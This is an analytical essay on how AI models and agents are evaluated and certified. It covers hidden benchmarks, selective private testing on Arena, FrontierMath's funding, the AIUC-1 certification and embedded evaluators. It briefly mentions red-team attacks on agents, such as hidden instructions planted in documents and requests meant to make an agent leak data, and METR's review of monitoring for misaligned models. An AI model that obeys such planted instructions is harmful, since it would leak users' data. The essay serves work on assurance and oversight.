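Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company scores 50 on medical knowledge and 80 on reasoning. On a public clinical test that weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35%, its overall score is 0.65 × 50 + 0.35 × 80 = 60.5. On a hidden version that weights the two equally, its score is 65, even though the company has not improved. If its matched customers' satisfaction is 55, the gap between score and satisfaction grows from 5.5 to 10. If their satisfaction is 70, the gap shrinks from 9.5 to 5.

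This is roughly what happened with Clinical Reasoning. Most of the benchmarks rewarded reasoning more than knowledge, so the companies had improved their models' reasoning, which raised the models' scores on the hidden clinical test.

Hiding the test items alone had no consistent effect. When Dave and colleagues hid the items but kept the original weights, each benchmark's gap widened in 40–70% of runs, about as often as chance would produce. They included memorisation in the change of weights rather than modelling it separately, so the simulation cannot show how much hiding a test helps by preventing memorisation.

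In the runs with simple rules, changing the weights while holding abilities fixed accounted for 93–96% of the effect, so the market contributed little in those runs. The simulated history still mattered, because predictions based on the companies' starting abilities would have been in the wrong direction for three benchmarks.

Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses and write that it "predicts no real market". They chose the benchmark weights and the six areas of ability themselves, and did not check customers' needs against what real users report. Four of the 13 benchmarks switch between narrowing and widening when measured only against customers who care a great deal about safety. They also did not test whether any real hidden benchmark shifts credit in this way. An evaluator could help answer that by publishing how many public and hidden questions test each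 skill.

### Private testing on Arena

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, uses visitors' requests instead of a fixed set of questions. A visitor types any request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each AI model's strength from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. A model that leads another by 100 points is expected to win about 64% of their contests.

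Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million Arena contests involving 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers could test several unreleased variants of a model and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. No academic laboratory tested unreleased variants. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks, and they disclosed this.

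Picking the highest of several variants' scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical variants will score about 20 points above its true level on average. If Arena then adds an equal number of new votes for that variant, the error falls to about 10 points, and it keeps shrinking as more votes arrive.

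Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. As Arena pointed out, the difference is consistent with chance because the margins of error were about 20 points, but a developer who can publish the higher score benefits even from a chance difference.

The size of the advantage is in dispute. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports its simulation results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points for testing ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for testing 20 in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the result depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants differed. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The objection is sound, and neither simulated figure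 should be treated as a measurement of Arena.

Even with fresh votes, developers keep the other advantage of private testing, which is finding the variant that Arena's visitors like best. LMArena considers this useful because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But it is useful only if the visitors' preferences match what other users need, and a developer with 27 attempts has more chances to exploit any difference.

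Developers also received unequal amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. Developers who run their own models on Arena can collect every request those models receive, while others may have access to only a fifth of the data involving their models.

Singh and colleagues tested whether Arena data helps by training models on different mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result does not show the same gain on Arena itself. The experiment does show that Arena data can help a model on Arena-like questions, though the data brought little improvement on other tasks.

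Part of the dispute was about definitions. LMArena objected that the study put open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. But the study's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding its 29.7% for other models with downloadable weights gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

LMArena denied favouring anyone, saying that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed and that its policy had been public since March 2024. Both sides could be largely right if the rule applied to everyone but only some developers knew how to use it.

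Arena has since become more open about its methods. Under its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena marks scores from pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It also publishes its ranking code, a log of changes to its method and a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that Arena had effectively retired 205 models, compared with 47 on the official list.

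The policy still sets no fixed limit on private variants, and Arena shares their results only with the developer. An outsider can therefore recompute a published score from the available data but cannot learn how many variants the developer tested beforehand.

Singh and colleagues think some of Arena's problems may have built up gradually through concessions to large developers. Arena now also earns money from those developers by selling evaluations to AI laboratories. Its press release *LMArena Raises $150 Million* lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with. Arena's annualized revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). A strict limit on private testing could now cost Arena business, though this does not prove that it favours its customers.

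### Who owns FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, almost all of them private, from the research organisation Epoch AI. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it reported a score of just over 25%, while earlier models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions.

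Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. Epoch may test any company's model on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly as the funder. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many of them did not know.

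Epoch acknowledged in a reply to the online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Epoch also arranged for OpenAI not to receive the solutions to 50 problems. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Romer objected that OpenAI would still own and see the questions. This is a weakness because a company with the questions could pay mathematicians to solve them.

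The scores show no clear sign that OpenAI's models benefited. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares problems whose solutions OpenAI has with those whose solutions it lacks:

| GPT-5.4 Pro's score | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch withholds the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

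Neither difference is statistically significant, and the one in Tier 4 is the opposite of what a leak would produce. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, also did better on the withheld Tier 4 problems, solving 50% of them and 18% of the others. The withheld problems may be easier. A better check would be whether the same pattern appears in models from other companies, which have seen neither set.

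Keeping the problems secret did not rule out shortcuts. GPT-5.4 solved one Tier 4 problem, apparently by finding a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

Differences in method may have affected the published scores more than leaks did. OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model solved over 32% of FrontierMath, while Epoch AI's run gave 11%, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, more computing power or a different set of problems, but did not know enough about OpenAI's methods to tell. On GPQA, a science test with public questions, Epoch found that developers' reported scores did not differ significantly from its own. GPT-5, for example, scored 85.7% in OpenAI's run and 84.5% in Epoch's.

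In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Scores rose, but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar (Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*).

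These errors lasted up to a year and a half after the benchmark's announcement. Outside mathematicians would probably have found some of them sooner if they could have read the problems. Publication would not have guaranteed this, since popular open benchmarks also contain errors that remain for years.

Epoch has since tried a design with public questions and no answers to keep secret. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The best of the five models scored 3%. A problem can't be reused once its solution is published, and few other fields have important open questions that a computer can mark.

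### Tests that are too dangerous to publish

Some tests measure whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Publishing these tests could do harm even if no model trained on them. A question about why an experiment failed may describe most of a working procedure, and the marking guide may supply the correction. Developers of models with fewer safeguards could also train them on the questions.

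A partial solution is to test related knowledge instead. WMDP, a public test from 2024, covers topics close to hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and leaves out questions judged too sensitive. Outsiders can inspect and rerun such a test. But a high score is only indirect evidence that a model could help with an actual weapon, so evaluators still need some private tests.

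Test questions that contain instructions for growing a dangerous virus remain dangerous after evaluators stop using them. Evaluators therefore cannot safely publish them at that point, which is the usual remedy for secrecy and works for mathematics problems. Instead, vetted experts from a second organisation, such as a government institute, would have to check the questions in private. They could then publish how many they had read, what share had errors and how often they agreed with the official answers.

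Dangerous questions in a test do not justify hiding who paid for it or how evaluators ran it. If they did, a developer could use safety as an excuse to conceal a weak test or an unfavourable result.

### What can stay secret

| Part of the evaluation | Ordinary test | Hazardous test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers in use | Secret | Secret |
| Retired questions | Public | Vetted reviewers only |
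| Method, prompts and scoring code | Public | Public, except for dangerous details |
| Owner, funder and who has seen the questions | Public | Public |
| Results | All runs, including unsuccessful ones | All runs, with dangerous answers removed |

No arrangement described here yet does all of this. Epoch now publishes FrontierMath's prompt, code, corrections and 12 sample problems. It also discloses the benchmark's funding, but did so only after OpenAI gave permission. Arena publishes its method and some of its data but withholds the private scores. Full results seem the hardest of the five parts to obtain, because developers have the most to lose from publishing them.

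An open method is useful even when it reveals a weakness. *AusClinBench* set its rule for judging models before testing any, but raised the pass mark to 95% after some results were in. It recorded the change and its date, so readers can take it into account.

Evaluators can also prove that they have not altered a secret test. Before the first run, they can publish a digital fingerprint of the questions, like those used in public certificate logs. Anyone who later receives the questions can check them against the fingerprint. A match does not show that the questions are good or that no developer has seen them.

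Regularly replacing questions and publishing the old ones would let outsiders find errors, though only after the questions had affected some scores. LiveBench, a benchmark launched in 2024, regularly adds new questions and delays publishing the latest ones. This works best where new questions are easy to produce. Epoch charges for access to the programs that mark answers to another set of unsolved problems, partly because each solution uses up a problem and new ones take a lot of work (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*). It promises to offer access on equal terms and give no one exclusive access.

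Secret questions can also make users dependent on the benchmark's owner, because nobody else can copy the questions as they could an open harness. If Epoch closed, another evaluator would need OpenAI's permission to keep using the core FrontierMath problems. Without that permission, it could not compare new models with old ones on the same questions. A contract could prevent this by naming a second organisation to keep a copy and run the test if the original evaluator stopped. Such a clause is much easier to agree before a benchmark becomes popular, when its owner has less to gain from refusing.

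## The market for AI audits and certificates

A business buying an AI agent can rarely check the seller's test results for itself, so it may ask for a certificate. In July 2025, a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, the first certification scheme designed specifically for agents. In *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, Goldman (2025) reported that AIUC had raised $15 million and planned to sell standards, audits and insurance together. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early employee of Anthropic, and his co-founder, Rajiv Dattani, is a former chief operating officer of METR.

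AIUC's founders took the idea from the history of insurance. Around 1900, American insurers were paying for fires caused by faulty electrical goods, so they funded Underwriters Laboratories, which wrote safety standards and tested products against them. AIUC hopes insurers will give AI companies a similar reason to be careful.

### How AIUC-1 works

AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls, or safeguards, some mandatory and some optional. They cover security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and harm to society. Kvist explained in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence* that AIUC starts from a database of past failures, such as Air Canada's chatbot inventing a refund policy. To address that failure, AIUC looks for a filter that checks an agent's answers against reliable sources, then tries to make the agent invent something anyway.

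Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the usual steps, which take four to eight weeks:

1. The company chooses which agents to certify, and AIUC compares their safeguards with the standard.
2. AIUC helps the company fill the gaps.
3. AIUC attacks the agents with test scenarios, such as hidden instructions in a document or requests designed to make an agent leak data.
4. An audit firm examines the evidence and decides whether the company meets the standard.

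AIUC then issues a certificate that lasts a year, and it repeats the technical tests every quarter. The company being certified pays, and Kvist confirmed that prices run from five to six figures. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. The January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added a large group of controls for voice agents, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*.

Many of AIUC's customers already have a report called SOC 2, which covers a company's general controls over its information systems. Kvist has compared AIUC-1 to it. The two schemes divide the work differently:

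| Task | AIUC-1 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Write the criteria | AIUC, with advice from a consortium | AICPA, the accountants' institute |
| Approve the auditors | AIUC | State boards license accountants; other accountants review their work |
| Attack the product with tests | AIUC | Not a standard part of the report |
| Examine the evidence | Audit firm | Audit firm |
| Issue the result | AIUC | Audit firm |
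| Sell insurance based on the result | AIUC, for an insurer | Nobody in the scheme |
| Pay for the work | The company under examination | The company under examination |

AIUC publishes the full text of its standard, so anyone can prepare for it. But a buyer who wants to know what AIUC tested, or how an agent did in its latest quarterly test, generally has to ask the seller.

### Scope, choice of auditor and incentives

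One of three questions the security specialist Zeltser raises in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* is what a certificate covers. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the seller decides what counts as one and which tools and data to include. A shop with two agents could certify the one that answers questions about opening hours and leave out the one that issues refunds. Buyers who saw only the certification mark might assume it covered both.

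The first certificate at a Big Four accounting firm was similarly narrow. KPMG (2026) announced in August that its agent aIQ Capture had earned it. This agent interviews the firm's own staff by voice and summarises their expertise, so the certificate is little evidence about any other agent KPMG uses. The announcement names the agent, so a careful reader can see this limit.

Zeltser also points out that the seller chooses the auditor, and that audit firms want the seller's business again next year. Zeltser adds that audit firms' promises of a "fast and easy" process have already damaged confidence in SOC 2. The profession seems to share some of this concern. Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA has issued guidance to help its reviewers find risks in SOC 2 work. AIUC limits the problem by running the technical tests itself, so an auditor who wanted to please a client could be lenient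 about documents but could not change the test results.

Zeltser considers AIUC's incentives the most important problem. AIUC writes the rules, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, and it earns more if more companies pass. The security researcher Zack Korman has argued that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC also helps companies fix the faults it finds and then judges the fixes. Schellman, the first firm accredited to audit against AIUC-1, says it acts only as an assessor, never as a consultant, but AIUC cannot say this of the whole scheme.

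AIUC also accredits the auditors itself, which adds to this concentration. By contrast, firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, can get accreditation from an outside body. The British standards body BSI has published a separate international standard for those certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006.

### Would insurance losses keep AIUC honest?

The founders reply that AIUC has money at stake. If a certified agent causes expensive harm, AIUC's insurance income falls. Kvist contrasted AIUC with Moody's, a credit rating agency that had only its reputation to lose when its ratings proved wrong in 2008.

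The size of this incentive depends on how the insurance works. Dattani described AIUC as a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies for an insurer. The insurer pays AIUC according to the profit on those policies. Large losses could reduce AIUC's pay to nothing, but AIUC would not have to pay the claims. The insurers that founded Underwriters Laboratories, by contrast, had to pay for fires out of their own money.

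Suppose, with invented numbers, that AIUC earns $50,000 a year from certifying an agent and receives 10% of the insurer's profit. A lenient test would keep the client but raise the yearly chance of a $2 million claim from 1% to 3%. The insurer's expected claims would rise by $40,000, but AIUC's expected share of the profit would fall by only $4,000. If the client had bought no insurance, AIUC would lose nothing directly.

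Being lenient with many clients would be more dangerous for AIUC. Kvist said that after large losses, insurers would stop working with AIUC and it would go out of business. Insurers also have the expertise and motive to check AIUC's work, which ordinary buyers often lack. Insurers' involvement is a better safeguard than reputation alone, but it works slowly. Certifiers are paid immediately, while Dattani recalled that disputes over early cyber insurance took years to pass through the courts.

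Insurance also covers some harms much better than others. An insurer can price a claim over a leaked customer file, but a catastrophe could exceed any policy's limit, and many of its victims might have no contract with anyone involved. AIUC-1's controls for such harms are also among the easiest to meet with paperwork. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists two that require a company to "implement or document" guardrails against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse. Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind the standard's safety and society controls, because documents alone can satisfy some of them.

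### How the certificate spread

AIUC-1 has gained support from organisations that buyers already trust. Schellman became its first accredited auditor in February (Schellman, 2026), and Sensiba also lists itself, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind. AIUC fully accredits a firm after a witness audit, which examines how the firm conducts a real audit.

| Date | Step | The organisation's own interest |
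|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Schellman becomes the first accredited auditor | Sells AIUC-1 audits |
| June 2026 | Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to its registry | Contributes to the standard |
| August 2026 | KPMG certifies an agent | Joins AIUC's consortium |
| October 2026 | AICPA and AIUC announce a joint offering | Represents the accountants who do SOC 2 work |
| November 2026 | Sensiba receives full accreditation | Sells AIUC-1 audits |

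The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit, now lets companies in its STAR registry display an AIUC-1 mark. Buyers use the registry to compare suppliers' security, so each new mark makes the certificate more familiar to them, which gives other suppliers a reason to get one.

Support from the AICPA, which also helped create the WebTrust audits, could have a larger effect. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported the AICPA's partnership with AIUC on 19 October. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes a combined assurance for AI agents, in which SOC 2 covers the company's general controls and AIUC-1 covers the agent.

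Joining an established scheme can help a newcomer get past the barrier in Arthur's model. Let's Encrypt did this when an older certificate authority vouched for it. AIUC-1 is now linked to a report that many business customers already request, and to a profession whose members can sell both. A rival scheme that tested agents better might still struggle without such a partner. Its prospects therefore depend heavily on whether the AICPA would offer it the same terms.

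This history is consistent with self-reinforcement, but growing demand for AI agents alone would produce much the same pattern. Some of the numbers also come from AIUC and its partners. Schellman's announcement in February described AIUC's consortium as more than 60 security leaders from Fortune 500 companies, while KPMG's in August described it as more than 250 from the Fortune 1000. Part of the growth may therefore come from the wider definition.

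A good test of path dependence would be whether sellers choose AIUC-1 over a certificate they consider better because customers recognise AIUC-1, but this can't be tested yet. Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, knows of no other published standard that is specific to agents and includes both certification and adversarial testing. Mindgard expects competition from the US standards agency NIST, ISO and industry groups.

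Switching away from AIUC-1 also still looks fairly easy. A certificate expires after a year, and Schellman and Sensiba already audit against several standards. Sensiba points out that a company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse some of its controls for AIUC-1, and companies could probably reuse AIUC-1 controls for a future rival in the same way. Switching would become harder if customers wrote AIUC-1 into long contracts, or if insurers based their prices on years of AIUC's private test data, which a new scheme could not copy as it could the published controls.

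### Do certified agents fail less often?

The announcements give the number of tests, companies and auditors, but they don't compare how often certified and uncertified agents cause harm in use. No public study appears to have done so either. AIUC-1 may well make agents safer, since companies have to fix faults before they pass. But a list of well-known customers is evidence of demand rather than safety, and many of those customers may have been careful before they were certified.

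KPMG's agent went through more than 900 technical tests. Aisha Tahirkheli, a KPMG principal responsible for the firm's ethical use of AI, told CFO Dive that the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities. She called the certificate "evidence of rigor" but said it gave no immunity from risk.

Statistics support her caution. If 900 tests were a random sample of an agent's real work and none produced a serious failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.33% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that handled 100,000 conversations would fail seriously about 330 times. The tests are actually deliberate attacks, so the failure rate in ordinary use may be much lower. But a persistent attacker who learns from each attempt could cause failures much more often than the tests do. Kvist accepted that every system can be breached with enough effort.

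A comparison of certified and uncertified agents could also mislead. Suppose careful companies' agents have a 2% chance of a serious failure each year and careless companies' agents have a 6% chance. If 80% of certified companies are careful, compared with 40% of uncertified companies, the failure rates will be 2.8% and 4.4%. Certified agents would fail about a third less often even if certification had no effect.

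Some companies sought AIUC-1 certification after passing other examinations. KPMG already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The audit software company Fieldguide already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 report, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026).

A fairer study would take companies that had all applied for certification, certify a randomly chosen half during the first year, and compare their failures with those of the companies still waiting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 4% to 2% a year, researchers would need about 1,140 agents in each group. Insurance claims could eventually supply some of the data, but only for insured agents. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the voice company ElevenLabs was the first to buy a policy backed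 by AIUC-1. Claims may also miss small AI losses, which Dattani said companies often absorb without telling an insurer.

The lack of evidence extends well beyond AIUC-1. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) found that most approaches to evaluating AI systems have no empirical evidence that they are usable or effective. They count an approach as effective only if using it causes the desired result, such as finding a system's faults. They tested their own method on a tool for labelling business documents and one for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. They found early signs that the method works but call for larger and longer studies.

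### Evaluators inside AI companies

AIUC mostly examines products that companies build on top of AI models. In late 2026, two developers of the most capable models implemented Amodei's idea of inside evaluators, who examine internal systems and practices as well as the finished model.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff members had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each with a defined scope. These evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

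These terms give outsiders more than a certificate does. The evaluators can publish criticism without asking the company's permission, whereas an AIUC-1 client can advertise its certificate and show the detailed report only to selected buyers. But the company still decides which evaluators to admit, and METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it examines. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners have legal powers, and a bank cannot end their access because it dislikes a report.

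METR's first findings suggest that inside access does not automatically make evaluators reluctant to criticize the company they assess. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report had understated the acceleration.

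In the same assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The reason may be sound, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see. In a separate review of Anthropic's account of the risk from misaligned models, METR said that the withheld examples gave it a lower opinion of the company's monitoring than the public evidence did. A note like this is valuable because readers learn whether the withheld evidence is more or less favourable than the published evidence.

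### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

Evaluators have also tried to set common terms before each company settles its own. One attempt is AEF-1, the standard that SecureBio used to review its own work. On 18 September 2026, more than 100 people signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which cites AEF-1 as an example of the terms it wants companies to adopt. The letter asks for five things:

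1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. AI companies do not own or govern them or have other significant business with them.
2. **Several points of view.** Each company admits more than one organisation and lets them explain where they disagree.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety, and within a time limit.
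4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators have safeguards against hostile lawsuits and keep their funding after an unflattering report.
5. **Access.** Evaluators can use the same systems and data as senior employees who do comparable work, with exceptions for customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data.

OpenAI's agreements meet the letter's request for several organisations. OpenAI's right to redact confidential information could be broader than the letter allows, because a company can call almost anything confidential. Anthropic's redactions are harder to judge, because the letter's terms allow redactions for intellectual property, and details that would speed up competitors plausibly qualify. Those terms might therefore have allowed Anthropic to remove the same evidence.

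The letter cites Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters of AEF-1. All three are evaluators, who benefit from the access and freedom the standard requires. Developers have more to lose, so their acceptance would be better evidence that it is spreading.

Dattani also signed the letter in a personal capacity. The letter concerns evaluators inside the leading AI developers, so it does not cover AIUC's usual certification work. If the letter's first condition applied to that work, AIUC would struggle to meet it, because AIUC may sell the same company a certificate, help with repairs and an insurance policy.

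### What happened to credit ratings

Zeltser compares AIUC-1 to credit ratings, which bond issuers pay for. Investors used to pay, but the main American agencies began charging issuers in the early 1970s. In 1975 the SEC let brokers keep less money in reserve against possible losses on their bonds if recognised agencies had rated the bonds highly. Other regulators adopted similar rules.

Ratings then had value regardless of their accuracy, because an investor who distrusted a rating might still need it to satisfy a regulator. Recognition also protected the established agencies, because a new agency had trouble attracting issuers without recognition and earning recognition without a track record. Before 2008 the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed.

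The payment model does not fully explain this failure. Issuers also paid for ratings of ordinary company bonds, and those ratings held up much better. The mortgage securities were new and complicated, and a few banks brought the agencies a lot of repeat business. AI agents resemble the mortgage securities more than ordinary bonds, because they are also new and complicated and have no long record of failures against which to check a certificate.

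The comparison with credit ratings fits AIUC-1 less well in other ways. No law gives an AIUC-1 certificate special value. AIUC alone issues it, so a company that fails cannot shop around for the same certificate, as banks could for a better rating. AIUC also has some income at risk through insurance. However, investors eventually learn which bonds have defaulted, while many failures of AI agents stay private, so a bad certificate could keep its reputation for longer than a bad rating.

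After a worldwide financial crisis, the practice of issuers paying for credit ratings proved harder to change than the text of the regulations. In 2010, Congress told regulators to remove ratings from their rules. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign agencies to certain securities, so that issuers could not choose who rated them, but the final law only required a study. Issuers still pay for most ratings, and the same three agencies still dominate the market.

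Regulators could make a similar mistake with AI by requiring audits that are too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The centre warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

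### Oversight of financial auditors after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned slightly more from selling Enron other services than from auditing it. Before the collapse, American accountants had largely supervised themselves, partly by having firms review one another.

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of listed companies and can punish them. It inspects the largest audit firms every year. The act also stopped auditors from selling many other services, such as bookkeeping and financial system design, to the companies they audit. Listed companies still pay for their own audits, but a committee of independent directors must choose the auditor.

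Without the ban, an auditor who designed a company's accounting system would later have to judge its own work. AIUC-1 certification has the same problem, because AIUC tests safeguards that it helped the company put in place. A similar rule for AI would let AIUC advise a company or certify it, but not both. This would make certification slower and more expensive, especially for small companies. Dattani recalled that AIUC's smallest customer had two or three employees when they began working together and needed a lot of help.

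Inspection is harder to transfer to AI audits. The PCAOB checks whether auditors gathered enough evidence to support their opinions, using detailed standards that the profession had developed over decades. An inspector of AI audits would often have no agreed standard for how much testing is enough. The PCAOB also has power because the law requires listed companies to have audits and forbids unregistered firms from doing them. AIUC-1 is voluntary, and SOC 2 reports still rely on reviews within the profession.

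Inspections still seem useful more than 20 years after the reform, since inspectors were finding inadequate audits as recently as 2025. Journal of Accountancy reports that the PCAOB's reviews that year found significantly fewer cases of insufficient evidence than those in 2024. This may reflect better audits, but the board does not choose all the audits it inspects at random, so the figures cannot describe the whole market.

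### Fast standards and habitual buyers

A private company can write a standard much faster than a legislature or an international committee. AIUC added controls for voice agents as they spread, and others when many companies adopted a new way of connecting agents to outside software. A standard reviewed only every five years would have missed both. AIUC could also remove a poor requirement from AIUC-1 within a few months.

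Buyers have good reason to want a standard like AIUC-1. If 50 suppliers each sell to 100 customers, a shared certificate reduces the number of assessments from 5,000 (one by each customer of each supplier) to 50 (one per supplier). Small suppliers gain the most because they would struggle to answer a hundred different questionnaires. Without AIUC-1, many customers might rely on the seller's promises, which would be worse than a certificate with conflicts of interest.

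But certificates save buyers effort because buyers don't look closely at the evidence. Once purchasing forms have a checkbox for "AIUC-1", a supplier with better evidence in an unfamiliar format may find it harder to sell. Staff who accept the usual certificate are also unlikely to be blamed if something goes wrong. Buyers can then keep asking for the first certificate they learned to recognise, even if few of them would choose it after reading the reports. Bramwell (2026) reported in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* that BlackLine, a finance software company, presented itself in November as the first platform of its kind to earn the certificate. Such announcements make sense only if sellers expect customers to recognise the name.

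Quarterly revision protects against outdated controls but does not change who holds which role. AIUC could replace every test in the standard and still write it, accredit the auditors and sell the insurance. SOC 2 changes more slowly and more openly. Licensed accountants use its criteria to assess information systems (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The AICPA has proposed a revision and is accepting public comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). The joint offering therefore combines criteria revised through public consultation with a standard revised by a company and its invited advisers.

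The roles would be easiest to separate now, while AIUC-1 has only six named audit firms and its certificates expire every year. An outside body could take over accrediting auditors without changing any of the controls. The American accreditation body ANAB already does this for certifiers of ISO/IEC 42001, and it has accredited Schellman and Sensiba. AIUC could also publish a summary of every quarterly test, including failures, and a procedure for suspending certificates. Mindgard found no public procedure for cases where a certified agent fails a retest.

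## Standards bodies and laws

Customers can stop asking for AIUC-1 at any time, but AIUC would be much harder to replace if a law accepted its certificate as proof of compliance. European law already gives this kind of backing to one AI standard, and Illinois will soon require AI developers to hire auditors.

### How a practice gains legal force

Since 1985, European Union product laws have stated general requirements and left the technical details to standards bodies. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does the same for high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants. The European Commission, the EU's executive, described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

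1. The law states a general requirement, for example that a high-risk system must be accurate and robust.
2. The Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a harmonised standard, which explains how to meet the requirement.
3. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, drafts the standard.
4. Commission officials check the text. If they approve it, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
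5. From then on, the law presumes that a company that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers.

Lawyers call the last step a presumption of conformity. A company may use another method, but it must convince the authorities that the method is good enough. Suppose a better test would save a company €20,000 a year, but proving that it satisfies the law would cost €100,000. The company would need five years to recover the money, so it would probably follow the standard. The presumption therefore creates a switching cost even when the alternative is better.

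Correcting a standard at this stage also takes several organisations. The committee has to agree on a new version, and the Commission has to check it and publish a new reference. If the European Parliament or a member state formally objects to a standard, the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. Dutch law contained a similar presumption for certificate authorities, which helped DigiNotar's weak security go unnoticed.

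Standards can also gain legal weight through the courts. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) note that a court may treat compliance with a widely accepted standard as evidence that a company took reasonable care. This evidence is not conclusive, but a company that used a better, less familiar test might lose some of this protection.

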